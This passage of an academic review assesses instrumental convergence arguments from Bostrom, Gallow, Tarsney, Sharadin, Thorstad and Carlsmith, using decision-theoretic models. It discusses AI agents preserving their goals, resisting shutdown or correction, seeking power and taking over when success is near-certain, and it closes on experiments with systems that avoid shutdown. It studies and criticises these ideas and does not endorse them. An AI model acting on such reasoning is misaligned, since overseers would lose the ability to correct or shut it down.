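
where $P_A(W)$ is the probability of world $W$ if she does $A$. Gallow counts a means as convergent if she has a better than $1/n$ chance of choosing it from $n$ options. This is a generous standard, since a means could pass it and still be very unlikely.

His basic result is that Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. The difference between their expected utilities is a sum of random amounts, each as likely to fall above its average as below it. So if she can only seize the solar system or dance the Macarena, she is as likely to prefer one as the other. However many acts there are, none can have more than an even chance of being her favourite, because it has to beat every rival and has only an even chance of beating any one of them.

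Gallow mostly considers what he calls grand-world decisions, in which each world includes a record of what Sia chose. Two acts then never lead to the same world, so she may care which one she performs. He thinks this is the right way to model a real agent. If Sia calculates digits of pi, she might prefer not to stop to repurpose humanity's atoms, and a model shouldn't rule that out. In such a decision each of $n$ acts has at least a $1/2^{n-1}$ chance of being chosen, which is 25% for three acts.

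### The three biases

With more than two options, the odds can be uneven. Suppose that Gallow draws the value of every world from the same bell curve, with standard deviation $\sigma$. One act leads to a particular world for certain, and each of two others amounts to a coin toss between two worlds. The value of a coin toss is an average of two draws, so it varies less than a single draw. In general, the standard deviation of an act's expected utility is

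$$\sigma\sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2}$$

which is $\sigma$ for the certain act and about $0.71\sigma$ for each coin toss. The certain act then has a 36.6% chance of being the best of the three, and each coin toss has 31.7%. The certain act is also the likeliest to be the worst, since its value varies more in both directions. This is Gallow's bias towards acts that leave less to chance.

He also finds a bias towards keeping one's desires. Sia will soon choose between $a$ and $b$, but she can first change her desires so that she is sure to choose $a$. If she keeps her present desires, she gets whichever of two worlds she now likes better. If she changes them, she gets one particular world, in which she has new desires and $a$. If the values she now gives the three worlds are drawn independently from the same distribution, that world is her favourite with probability 1/3, so she keeps her desires with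 probability 2/3. If she were choosing among ten options instead of two, the probability of keeping them would be 10/11. Turner's theorem about shutdown rests on the same arithmetic.

Gallow says that this holds in many decisions, but not all. He also distinguishes it from a bias towards survival, because an agent that dies hasn't changed its desires, even though it hasn't kept them.

The remaining bias is towards choices that allow more choices later. Each day Sia can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. With five prizes, taking the first is best only if it is her favourite, so she waits four times in five. The game resembles the one-way street with five parking places, except that taking a prize is final, so waiting leaves her more options.

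Philosophers disagree about how a rational agent should handle a series of choices. A "resolute" agent picks the best overall plan and sticks to it. A "sophisticated" agent predicts what she will want to do later and takes that as given. Gallow finds the bias in both, though its size may differ. The resolute agent has it because most of her plans begin with waiting, and the sophisticated agent has it because she compares the first prize with the best of all the others.

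### What is missing from Bostrom's list

Gallow recovers only one of Bostrom's five convergent values, the preservation of goals. He finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, better technology or resources. Cognitive enhancement may even leave more to chance, because Sia can't foresee what she will choose once she is cleverer. If she is very disruptive, her survival may also leave more to chance than her death.

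To show that keeping choices open differs from staying alive, he imagines Sia playing Russian roulette. She can take a safe option, which ends the game, or pull the trigger, with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Suppose she can pull the trigger at most three times, so she can plan to pull it zero, one, two or three times. If she is equally likely to adopt any of these four plans, she has a 75% chance of starting by pulling the trigger, although the three-pull plan would kill her 42% of the time.

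The example proves that the two biases can favour different options, but this result depends on the rule that the safe option ends the game. An agent that survives usually has more decisions ahead of it than one that doesn't, and then a bias towards future choices would favour survival.

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, challenges even the item that Gallow keeps. It denies that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. The paper argues that an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take the means to a goal it has, because it no longer has that goal. Gallow's derivation seems to escape this objection because his Sia judges the change before making it, by the desires she has then. If she wants $b$ and knows that the change will lead her to $a$, she has a reason not to make it. The objection looks more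 damaging to the idea that an agent whose goals simply drift has made a mistake.

### Why the biases hardly support a forecast of doom

Bostrom calls existential catastrophe the "default outcome" of creating superintelligence. Gallow thinks the three biases he identifies support this only weakly, even if Sia's desires are random. People asked to name a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are not likely to say either. In the same way, Sia might be somewhat more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening without being likely to exterminate humanity.

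It's also unclear which way the biases point. The world may be more predictable without humans, but a plan to eliminate them leaves a lot to chance because it depends on how they respond. Humans might threaten Sia's future options, but living among other agents also gives her more decisions to make. People who might tamper with her desires might also help to satisfy them. Gallow concedes that an agent inclined to preserve its desires may not let us shut it down to change them. That could be serious if developers were relying on being able to correct a system later, although it falls well short of extermination.

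Gallow concludes that the thesis contains "grains of truth" but is "mostly false", and that we need empirical work on which desires AI systems will have, if they have any. He calls it "mostly false" because, for most items on the list, there are decisions in which a random Sia is no more likely to pursue them than not. But Bostrom claimed only that these items help in a wide range of situations. Some decisions without a bias don't refute that, and Gallow can't say how common such decisions are because he puts no probabilities on the decisions Sia might face.

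### Equal odds between plans

After Gallow posted a draft of *Instrumental Convergence?* online, a reader raised an objection about what the basic result means for sequences of actions. Sia is as likely to prefer a plan to make a million small changes to the world as a plan that begins by improving technology and then makes 999,999 larger changes. But we want to know whether her best plan is likely to begin with improving technology. Equal odds between individual plans don't settle that, just as somebody who holds 90 of 100 lottery tickets will probably win even though each ticket has the same chance.

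Gallow had already answered that there are two opposing biases here. There may be more power-seeking plans, because gaining power early gives Sia more options later, but the results of those plans are also less predictable. He had no idea which bias would be stronger. The reader then modified the example to remove both. In the new version, everything is predictable, and improving technology makes each later change ten times as large without adding any actions.

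In this version, Gallow's bell-curve model gives technology no advantage, because every plan leads to a different world, each world is equally likely to be Sia's favourite, and the same number of plans start with each action. The reader nevertheless expected most agents to improve technology, which is sensible if similar worlds tend to have similar value. Small changes then leave Sia in a world she likes about as much as the present one, while large changes could take her to a much better one.

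Under Gallow's third condition, we can't infer Sia's opinion of a world with 1,001 paperclips from her opinion of an otherwise identical world with 1,000. Other readers have objected to the condition for this reason. A random draw from Gallow's population would therefore almost never produce an agent like the ones Bostrom describes, such as a paperclip maximiser or a calculator of pi.

Gallow defended his distribution as the most natural one he could think of, and asked his critics to propose a better one. That is a fair request to make of anyone who assumes complete ignorance of an agent's goals and still concludes that the agent would be dangerous, but less so of someone who thinks AI systems will have recognisable goals. One reader, himself a skeptic about instrumental convergence, wrote that the only non-arbitrary distribution is the one that actual training produces. If he is right,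 decision theory can't tell us which distribution to use.

### Power as a range of lotteries

Tarsney thinks the thesis contains more truth than Gallow allows. In his model, agents move through a decision tree of choices and chance events until they reach one of a finite number of outcomes. A lottery is a probability distribution over those outcomes, and an agent is more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries.

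He also draws the agent's utilities at random, but with weaker assumptions. He assumes that any reshuffling of utilities among the outcomes is equally likely, that no range of possible utilities has zero probability, and that the agent is almost certain to prefer some outcome to another. He doesn't require independence, but his reshuffling rule still prevents neighbouring outcomes from having especially similar utilities, so it excludes much the same structure as Gallow's third condition.

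Tarsney treats an instrumental goal as a ranking of the situations an agent could put itself in. Suppose that a random agent has two options, one of which leads to a higher-ranked situation. The goal is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose that option, strictly convergent if it is more likely to, and absolutely convergent if it chooses it with probability 1. This must hold for every distribution that meets his assumptions. He then compares four ways of ranking situations by power:

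| A situation gives more power if its lotteries... | Grade of convergence |
|---|---|
| include all those of the other situation, and more | Strict |
| extend beyond the other's in every direction | Absolute |
| include a copy of the other's with the outcomes relabelled, and more | Weak |
| extend beyond such a relabelled copy in every direction | Strict |

Suppose there are three outcomes, worth 1, 0.5 and 0 to an agent. Without money, it can raise the probability of any outcome it picks to 50%, leaving 25% for each of the others. With money, it can raise the probability to 90%, leaving 5% for each. Its expected utility is 0.625 without money and 0.925 with it. An agent with different preferences would get different figures, but it would also do better with money unless all three outcomes were worth the same to it. This agent would even accept a risk of up to about 32% of the worst outcome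 for a chance at the money, since

$$(1-p)\times 0.925 > 0.625 \quad \text{when} \quad p < 0.324$$

Gallow complained that if power means the ability to achieve your ends without giving anything up, then it is useful by definition, just as birthday candles are if you give up nothing to have them. Tarsney accepts that his results for the first two rankings are elementary, but he thinks they are still informative because they show that agents may give something up or take a risk to gain power, and because they cover some of the more specific goals on Bostrom's list.

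Survival adds to the lotteries an agent can choose from. A dead agent has only one, which a living agent could presumably also get by doing nothing. Free information never takes a lottery away either, because the agent can ignore what it learns. Money, energy and computing power would improve an agent's chances whatever it wanted, though Tarsney says this involves quite a bit of idealisation. He also admits that one real option rarely includes everything another offers, because nearly every choice closes off something.

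These two rankings also let the argument work one goal at a time, an advantage he doesn't stress. Having more lotteries to choose from can't make a paperclip maximiser worse off, and if they extend in every direction, it makes the maximiser better off. It doesn't matter that a random draw would hardly ever produce a paperclip maximiser.

### When power gives no ranking

No ranking that compares every pair of situations can be convergent, even weakly. Tarsney proves this with a choice between removing the outcome an agent likes least and boosting the probability of the one it likes best. Suppose there are four outcomes. If the agent removes one, it gets each of the other three with probability 1/3. If it boosts one, it gets that outcome with probability 1/2 and each of the others with probability 1/6.

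| Agent | Remove the worst | Boost the best |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent would rather remove the worst outcome, and the hard-to-please one would rather raise the chance of its single favourite. Tarsney's assumptions allow random agents to be mostly one kind or mostly the other. We therefore can't say which option gives more power, in a sense that predicts choices, without knowing something about how the agents came to have their goals.

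In this case, an agent does better to remove the worst outcome if it lies further below the average than the best one lies above it, and better to boost the best if the reverse is true. Gallow assumes that every utility is as likely to fall a given distance below its expected value as above it, so the two possibilities are equally likely. His more definite answer comes from this symmetry, which is an extra assumption about goals that doesn't follow from ignorance of them.

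### Close to absolute power

Tarsney finds the thesis more predictive for an agent that could get absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. In the example with four outcomes, absolute power is worth 1 to both agents, since each can choose an outcome it likes. If an agent instead has near-absolute power and can give any outcome a 97% chance, with 1% for each of the others, that power is worth 0.99 to the easy-to-please agent and 0.97 to the hard-to-please one.

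The two agents would accept different risks to gain absolute power. Without it, the hard-to-please agent can expect a utility of only 1/2, so it would accept any risk of the worst outcome below 50%. The easy-to-please agent can already secure a utility of 1 by removing the worst outcome, so it should accept no risk. Tarsney makes the same exception when he says that absolute power will tempt most such agents unless their prospects are already very good or the downsides are very large.

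An agent among many rivals is harder to predict. Absolute power is out of its reach, and seeking more power may be dangerous and require it to give up other things it wants, such as a quiet private life. Tarsney thinks we may learn relatively little from the thesis about AI systems in a world like that.

He leaves several other questions open, including how likely an agent is to be averse to seeking power. He suggests that if we know nothing about its preferences, we should think an attraction to power just as likely, but he says the matter needs its own paper. One agent's power also doesn't always reduce another's. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept any topping the others suggest, each has absolute power over the pizza. He expects one agent's power to reduce others' power at least partly when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, but he proves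 nothing about disempowerment.

### More likely than what?

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin starts from the widely accepted view that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if doing it promotes one of its goals. For example, putting up an umbrella promotes the goal of staying dry, unless the umbrella is full of holes. This approach doesn't need a probability distribution over goals, but Bostrom's argument then needs the premise that acting to acquire extreme levels of resources promotes almost any goal. Sharadin asks what baseline we are using if we read "promotes" as "makes more likely", which is a natural reading.

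Two obvious baselines for judging whether an action promotes a goal fail. The first is doing nothing. Suppose Artie will get a job only if he does nothing. Doing nothing clearly promotes his goal, but it can't make the goal more likely than doing nothing does. The second baseline is how likely the goal was just before the action. Artie will probably publish regularly, so he has about a 91% chance of tenure. Publishing sporadically would give him a 75% chance, and never publishing would give him almost none. On this account, publishing sporadically works against his getting tenure, which Sharadin finds absurd.

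His solution is that an action promotes a goal only relative to some alternative. Publishing sporadically promotes tenure compared with never publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly. Reasons then have to be contrastive too. A man called Brett has a reason, almost whatever he wants, to cook and eat people rather than cook and eat poison. This gives us no cause to fear him unless those are his only options.

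Sharadin thinks Bostrom's argument has the same weakness. Almost any agent has a reason to acquire extreme levels of resources rather than none, but this is dangerous only if those are its only options, and we could prevent that by guaranteeing every agent a basic income. A reason to acquire extreme rather than moderate levels would be dangerous in many situations, but most agents needn't have one. For example, someone who wants to buy a stick of gum right now is as likely to succeed with a dollar as with a million. Sharadin argues that the weakness remains on an alternative account, on which an action promotes a goal by bringing the world closer to fitting it.

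The gum example is convenient because a dollar makes success nearly certain and the buyer has no time to use more money. Bostrom's agent with its 32 paperclips is harder to satisfy, because each further check of the count makes success slightly more likely, and on Sharadin's definition any increase is enough to promote a goal. Sharadin suspects that such reasons to act would usually be extremely weak, which is a better reply than the gum example. An agent acts on a weak reason only if it has nothing better to do with its time, so the outcome again depends on what else it wants.

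This is compatible with Tarsney's results. An agent that can already get its favourite outcome for certain gains nothing from additional lotteries. The disagreement is about how many agents would be in that position, which depends on how common goals like buying gum are compared with goals like calculating as many digits of pi as possible.

### Could a defender of Bostrom accept either restatement?

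| Bostrom's value | Gallow | Tarsney |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | No general bias; it depends on the decision | Strictly convergent, if a living agent could match what its death would bring about |
| Preservation of goals | A bias in many decisions | Not tested, because the agents are certain that their goals won't change |
| Cognitive enhancement | No general bias; may leave more to chance | At least weakly convergent where it amounts to free information |
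| Better technology | No general bias; may leave more to chance | Not treated separately |
| Resources | No general bias | Some support, if they help with every possible aim |

Gallow and Tarsney agree that random agents tend to keep their options open, and that this doesn't show that catastrophe is the default. They disagree about survival mostly because they let an agent care about different things. In Tarsney's model, a living agent that does nothing can reach the same outcomes as a dead one. In Gallow's grand-world decisions, being alive and idle is a different world from being dead, and Gallow's agent, Sia, may happen to prefer being dead. Her two choices then have no lotteries in common, so Tarsney's first two rankings don't apply. Tarsney's model fits an agent that cares only about paperclips and values its survival only as a means, while Gallow's better fits one that also cares about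 its own existence or conduct.

Gallow repeatedly reminds readers that "more likely" doesn't mean "likely". Tarsney says that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. Both are right, since Gallow is disputing a claim about the default outcome and Tarsney is considering what would justify concern.

A defender of Bostrom has good reason to reject Gallow's restatement, because its random draw almost entirely excludes the goals in Bostrom's own examples. But a defender who rejects it can no longer argue from the size of the space of possible minds alone, and has to say which goals AI systems are likely to have and why.

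Tarsney's restatement is closer to what Bostrom meant, since both philosophers make their most definite claims about an agent without serious rivals. A defender could accept it as the core of the thesis, but would have to either give up some of the "wide range of situations" in Bostrom's wording or add premises about goals that let him rank more options. Some philosophers still rely on the thesis without stating such premises. In a reply to their critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne list it among their challenges to the hope that aligning AI with human values will save us, because it suggests AI systems will seek power and self-preservation. Tarsney's results give that suggestion some support, especially for a system that could realistically expect to win.

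## The version that arguments for AI catastrophe need

Gallow and Tarsney both find that random agents tend to keep their options open. A critic can accept this without learning whether AI could cause a catastrophe. Someone who wants to settle that question has a reason to start from an argument for catastrophe rather than from the most defensible version of the thesis. They can then find the step that relies on instrumental convergence and ask how strong a claim that step requires. Thorstad does this with Carlsmith's argument in his 2026 paper.

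### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, argues from six premises about the years up to 2070. Thorstad gives them labels:

1. Possibility: it will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy and persuasion, and that make plans and understand what power would do for them.
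2. Incentives: there will be strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. Alignment Difficulty: it will be much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways, on any input they meet in use, than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Power-Seeking: some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways, together causing, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage.
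5. Disempowerment: some of this power-seeking will add up to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity.
6. Catastrophe: this will be an existential catastrophe.

Each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true, so Carlsmith can estimate a probability for each and combine them. In April 2021 he put the chance that all the premises are true at about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. Thorstad restates the premises as plain assertions, without the conditions. This makes them easier to discuss, but it obscures that Carlsmith himself thinks they are probably not all true. To weaken such an argument, a critic has to give a reason for assigning a premise a lower probability, not just point out that nobody has proved it.

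### Where convergence comes in

Carlsmith uses instrumental convergence to support the premises about alignment and power-seeking. He imagines an AI system that runs the electricity grid for two towns. Because of a flaw in its objectives, it sends power to only one of them during certain storms. This is harmful, but it doesn't threaten humanity's future. The system would be much more dangerous if it also hacked into other computers to plan its deliveries better, or resisted people who tried to take it off the grid.

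Suppose a capable, strategically aware system is less than fully aligned, and some of its misaligned behaviour involves planning towards a problematic objective. On his version of the thesis, we should then expect it, "in general and by default", to seek power in unintended ways too.

This covers only systems whose objectives are already flawed. It also predicts less about them than it seems to, because a system fails Carlsmith's test for full alignment about power if it would seek power on any physically possible input. A system that would seek power only in circumstances it will never meet still counts as support for the claim. Carlsmith needs his later premises to argue that such failures lead to actual damage.

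He calls the thesis an empirical claim and describes two ways it could fail. Training might teach the grid system never to consider plans that involve seeking power, or to consider them but score them very low. He thinks it would be a "delicate dance" to produce a system that kept overlooking something obvious from its own model of the world. But he lists this part of his argument among the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead.

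Some people object that most humans aren't especially hungry for power. Carlsmith replies that gaining power usually takes them too much effort. Few people devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Thorstad doesn't doubt that people take money when it's easy to get, so this reply doesn't address his view. Picking up the cheque harms nobody, whereas robbing a bank does, and Carlsmith grants that people sometimes hold back because they care about ethical constraints for their own sake.

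### How badly misaligned?

Thorstad argues that the premises about disempowerment and catastrophe need Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity. He finds an informal argument for it in Carlsmith and other writers, who argue that humanity will soon deploy a wide range of misaligned agents and that such agents would probably pursue certain things to that degree.

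The difficulty is that the usual definitions of "misaligned" are broad enough to include a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea. Under those definitions, it's easy to believe that companies will deploy misaligned systems, but there is no reason to expect those systems to take over the world.

The argument therefore needs a severe kind of misalignment, and Thorstad suggests two. In "catastrophic underweighting", the agent considers human disempowerment much less bad than it should. In "rapid swamping", it values something else so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighs the badness of human disempowerment. For example, an agent might value human disempowerment at minus one million and each paperclip at plus one. It would strongly object to disempowering us, but would still do it to gain 1,000,001 paperclips.

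Thorstad then asks why anyone should expect misalignment this severe. One possible reason is that designers may reward the wrong thing. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligence that has to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Another possible reason is that a system may learn the wrong goal even from a sensible reward, as when an agent that had learned to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests.

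Thorstad accepts that such failures happen and may escape detection, but he doubts that they will become severe enough. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. It suggested sensible strategies and, when asked, refused to consider giving everyone tumours. He takes this to show that language models understand the unstated limits on a goal.

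Carlsmith already expected capable systems to understand what people want, since they need to in order to be useful. He thought the hard part was getting them to pursue it for its own sake. GPT-4o's answer is evidence of understanding, but it's much weaker evidence about what a system would do with a real task and the means to carry it out. Thorstad, however, is asking for a reason to expect severe misalignment, not trying to prove that AI is safe. Carlsmith's own examples don't supply that reason. One is a boat-racing program that drove in circles to hit the same targets repeatedly, which shows that objectives can go wrong but not how badly.

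### Premise shifting

Thorstad says theorists tried to prove a stronger result partly because informal arguments like this one had persuaded so few opponents. He focuses on *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* and borrows an example from it. An agent can enter the room on the left, enter the room on the right, or shut down, and it can't reverse its choice. The room on the right has two states in which the agent can stay for ever. The room on the left has only one, though the agent can also alternate between that state and another. The theorem implies that, under most reward functions, the right room is better than the left, and either room is better than shutdown.

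Thorstad calls his first objection premise shifting. He thinks the theorem supports a different claim, which he calls Shutdown Avoidance: an agent pursuing goals that would permanently disempower humanity will probably resist attempts to switch it off. This is a useful reply to people who say we could always unplug such an agent. But it assumes that the agent has such goals, which is what Catastrophic Goal Pursuit was supposed to show is likely.

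He considers two ways to close the gap. The first is that an agent might seize every available resource to keep its options open. But as Gallow pointed out, getting rid of humans could also remove options, and valuing options doesn't mean valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe. The second is that the theorem is explicitly about power, but an agent that wants to save the whales would also seek power in the paper's sense.

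Thorstad's wording slightly understates the theorem. The theorem applies to harmless goals as well as catastrophic ones, so it gives some reason to expect resistance to shutdown even from agents that aren't hostile to us. Thorstad acknowledges that such resistance would lead to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit if agents saw disempowering humanity as necessary for avoiding shutdown. But nothing in the model makes this likely.

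### Dreamland

Thorstad next questions how durable the threat is. A danger that engineers can easily remove isn't much of an existential risk, and he describes a way to remove this one.

Suppose the single shutdown state were replaced with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can enter but never leave. The agent can move between any two of these states in one step, and it does only harmless things there, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do in either room. The theorem then gives Dreamland the same advantage over both rooms that the rooms had over shutdown. If there were 98 places to settle in Dreamland and two outside it, the highest reward would be in Dreamland for 98% of the possible reward assignments.

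A defender of the theorem can accept that most agents would choose Dreamland, but then the designers have an easy fix, because agents that won't shut down will count sheep instead. Or the defender can say that a sophisticated agent would recognize the trick and value all of Dreamland's states about equally. Thorstad has "considerable sympathy" for this second reply, but it gives up the counting argument. If a hundred similar states count as one, we can't conclude that agents will avoid shutdown just because it is one state among many.

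Dreamland would not work as a safety measure. It contains no paperclips, so a paperclip maximiser would stay out however many states it had. The maximiser avoids shutdown for the same reason, regardless of the number of states. So the example is a strong objection to using the theorem to predict what real agents will do, but it doesn't weaken Bostrom's informal argument. The online reader who complained in 2021 about dividing shutdown into several states had already found the weakness in the count. Thorstad adds the dilemma about how to respond to it.

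### What permuted values can tell us

His remaining objection concerns the way the theorem shuffles rewards. He gives the example's eight states the values (3,0,0,2,2,0,1,1), starting with shutdown, and then swaps shutdown's value with that of another state:

| Values | Shutdown | Start | Left room | Right room | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 0 | 0, 2, 2 | 0, 1, 1 | Shut down |
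| After a swap with the right room | 1 | 0 | 0, 2, 2 | 0, 1, 3 | Go right |
| After a swap with the left room | 2 | 0 | 0, 3, 2 | 0, 1, 1 | Go left |

For a very patient agent, shutdown is the single best choice in only about 19% of the permutations of these eight numbers. But the agent in the first row shuts down, because it acts on the values it has. What it would do with different values doesn't influence it, which is why Thorstad calls facts about permutations "motivationally inert".

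He also considers a more charitable reading, on which the theorem is about luck. Perhaps the agent could easily have had one of the other arrangements, so if we trained many such agents, we would expect many of them to avoid shutdown.

Thorstad answers with an example about himself. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at minus 100. Swapping the two numbers would make him prefer robbery, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have grown up that way. Suppose he also values blackmail at minus 150 and murder at minus 500. There are 24 ways to assign the four values to the four acts, and 18 of them make some crime the best option. That doesn't mean he had a 75% chance of becoming a criminal, because his values didn't come from a random shuffle.

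This is a decisive objection to reading the permutations as a forecast, and it fits Turner's later doubts about counting arguments. But it leaves open how easily training could produce dangerous values. Thorstad thinks that even a superintelligence with imperfect training data and moral learning would reliably conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. But an agent can reach that conclusion without caring about it, and Thorstad himself is only a loose guide to how an AI would turn out, since he had a human childhood.

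### What changed after 2024

Thorstad raised five challenges in his 2024 working paper on the theorems. In 2026 he keeps two of them, premise shifting and threat durability, and replaces the other three with the objection about permuted values.

One of those was the "wise fool problem", his complaint that the theorems portray agents as wise enough to overpower humanity but foolish enough to fit simple models from reinforcement learning. He was right to drop this as a separate objection, because the theorems don't assume that the agent's thinking is simple.

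His "designer neutrality" challenge was that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who build AI, and so show at most that those people should use some judgment. He keeps this point in the newer objection, where he asks how an agent came to have its values. His "amorality" challenge was that the theorems concern agents with little moral understanding or motivation, and he repeats part of it when he discusses language models.

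The 2026 paper also addresses the informal argument from misalignment, which the working paper did not examine separately, but it leaves Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model to a longer version that Thorstad offers on request. This omission matters because in 2024 he conceded that their premise, if true, might establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, though he objected that it would do so through familiar trade-offs between values and not through instrumental convergence. The newer paper therefore doesn't show that every theorem falls short, and Thorstad claims only that many of his remarks should apply to extensions of Turner's results.

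### "Some" systems or "a wide range"?

Carlsmith's premise is that some misaligned systems will seek power. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates it as a claim about "some" capable, misaligned systems. *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), describes the worry that some AI systems will seek power, get it and go awry. Thorstad's claim, by contrast, is about a wide range of agents.

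| Claim | Which systems? | What would they do? |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's version of instrumental convergence | Misaligned systems that plan towards a problematic objective | Seek power in unintended ways on at least one possible input |
| Carlsmith's premises about power-seeking and disempowerment | Some deployed systems | Seek power that adds up to the disempowerment of humanity |
| Catastrophic Goal Pursuit | A wide range of intelligent agents | Seek power to a degree that would disempower humanity |

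The difference can be very large. Suppose companies deploy $N$ systems, and each has an independent probability $q$ of seeking power in a dangerous way. The chance that at least one does so is

$$1-(1-q)^N$$

If there are 1,000 systems and $q$ is 1%, the chance that at least one engages in dangerous power-seeking is about 99.996%. "Some" systems would almost certainly engage in it, even though 99 out of 100 can be expected to behave well.

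The assumption of independence favors Carlsmith's argument. A thousand copies of one model have much the same values, and if they all behave alike, the chance stays at 1%. A small number of offenders also makes his next premise harder to support, because ten rogue systems would have to overcome humanity and perhaps 990 systems still working for it. Carlsmith allows for many modest grabs for power that are catastrophic only in aggregate, but that requires many systems. His argument could work with a few very powerful offenders or many weaker ones, but probably not with a few weak ones.

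So the argument needs only a narrower claim than Catastrophic Goal Pursuit as Thorstad words it, namely that some of the systems people deploy will seek enough power, separately or together, to disempower humanity. His objections to the theorems apply equally to this claim, because counting permutations is no better evidence about a few agents than about many. His reply to the argument from misalignment is somewhat weaker here, because good behaviour by a typical language model is evidence against a claim about a wide range of agents but doesn't rule out a few bad exceptions. He can still fairly ask what would cause even a few severe cases.

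### A premise that nobody states

Thorstad presents Catastrophic Goal Pursuit as something the argument "needs to claim". He doesn't attribute it to anyone, and the restatements he quotes from other writers are no stronger than Goal Realization.

Attacking an unstated premise can be fair, because people often leave out part of what they rely on. Someone who says the match will be off because it's raining must be assuming something about how rain affects matches. A critic may supply the missing premise and dispute it, as long as the argument fails without it and no weaker premise would support the argument. In this case the critic could fairly supply "heavy rain usually stops play here", but not "any drizzle always stops play".

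By this test, Thorstad is right that the argument is missing a step between "power is useful" and "humanity loses control", and that its defenders should supply it. But the claim he supplies for them is stronger than they need, because "some" would be enough in place of "a wide range". He could fix this by rewording the claim he criticizes, and most of his paper would still hold.

### How defenders fill the gap

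Tarsney responds to the 2024 paper and fills the gap by adding two premises to the claim that agents have a default tendency to seek power. He doesn't claim that many agents will try to rule the world. The first premise is that we can't be extremely confident, before deploying a new agent, that we have trained this tendency out of it. The second is that a superhuman agent that valued power would put humanity at catastrophic risk. It might disempower us by gaining power, use its power for a final goal that was terrible for us, or harm us while seeking power, for example by wiping us out so that we could never threaten it.

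This argument requires only a risk that we can't confidently rule out. That makes it easier to defend than a prediction, but it depends mostly on alignment being difficult, and Tarsney says it's unclear whether alignment will turn out to be hard. He isn't sure how much weight to give the whole argument, and set out only to vindicate one of its premises. Thorstad doesn't address Tarsney's reply in his 2026 paper.

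Bales and colleagues also say that these arguments aim for plausibility, not proof or very high probability. But they agree with much of Thorstad's complaint. They write that what matters is whether power would be useful for the goals future systems actually have, which may not be typical of goals in general. Instrumental convergence could therefore be true but irrelevant. They add in a footnote that the danger might not depend on instrumental convergence, because people could deliberately give AI systems the goal of seeking power. A critic who refuted Catastrophic Goal Pursuit would still have to address that possibility.

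Carlsmith has since revised his account, writing in a February 2025 essay that he had left the idea of instrumental convergence "too amorphous". He now requires that going rogue be the AI's best option overall, given everything it cares about, rather than just that the AI have some incentive to seek power. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* similarly requires that an attempted takeover have some realistic chance of success from the AI's point of view.

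Carlsmith illustrates this with an employee who could try to steal $10 million by hacking into her company's payment system. She has about an even chance of getting away with it, but would then have to live under a false identity. In simplified form, she does better by trying only if

$$pA + (1-p)F - I > N$$

Here $p$ is her chance of success, $A$ is what the money would be worth to her in that new life, and $F$ is the value of failing, which includes the risk of prison. $I$ is how much she objects to the lying and stealing, and $N$ is the value of keeping her job. If $A$ is 100, $F$ is minus 100, $I$ is 20 and $N$ is 30, the theft is worth minus 20 to her, so she stays honest.

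A superintelligence that could take over the world very easily and in many different ways has almost no chance of failing, so $p$ is close to 1. It can probably also find a route that doesn't violate its scruples, so $I$ is close to 0. The condition then reduces to $A > N$, and Carlsmith says that "only very weak forms" of instrumental convergence are enough to meet it. He finds it worryingly plausible that an AI could get into this position, but thinks we may well be able to prevent it. He considers the case for expecting a takeover much less clear if the AI lacks this overwhelming advantage.

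This is the best available answer to Thorstad, because it explains how a modest reason to want power could lead to a catastrophic result. It also makes Catastrophic Goal Pursuit more believable for one kind of agent, much as Tarsney's results are most predictive for agents close to absolute power. But an easy takeover removes only the agent's objections to the steps along the way. If Thorstad's bank robber objects to the harm to the victims, he won't find any route acceptable. Similarly, if an AI thinks it terrible for humanity to lose control of its future, that lowers $A$ itself, whatever route the AI takes. The defender therefore still has to explain why a system that could take over so easily would care so little about what humanity lost.

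## What the behaviour of trained AI systems shows about each version

Experiments can partly show what real AI systems care about and how far they will go to get it. Since 2025 researchers have had systems capable enough to test, but some versions of the thesis are easier to test than others. Goal Realization is a claim about what would be useful, and in most experiments researchers make a means useful by design, so the results hardly bear on it. Goal Pursuit and Omohundro's claim about defaults are predictions about what agents do, so behaviour can count for or against them. The power-seeking theorems don't directly predict what trained networks will do, for the reasons Turner gave, so these experiments don't test them.

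A system that avoids being shut down may have any of at least three reasons, and they predict different things:

| Why the system did it | What should change its behaviour | What this would support |
|---|---|---|
| Staying on helped with its task | Making survival useless for the task | Goal Pursuit, for Bostrom's reason |
| It imitated text about AI | Different training text, or fewer cues that suggest a story | Goal Pursuit as a description of behaviour, but not Bostrom's reason for it |
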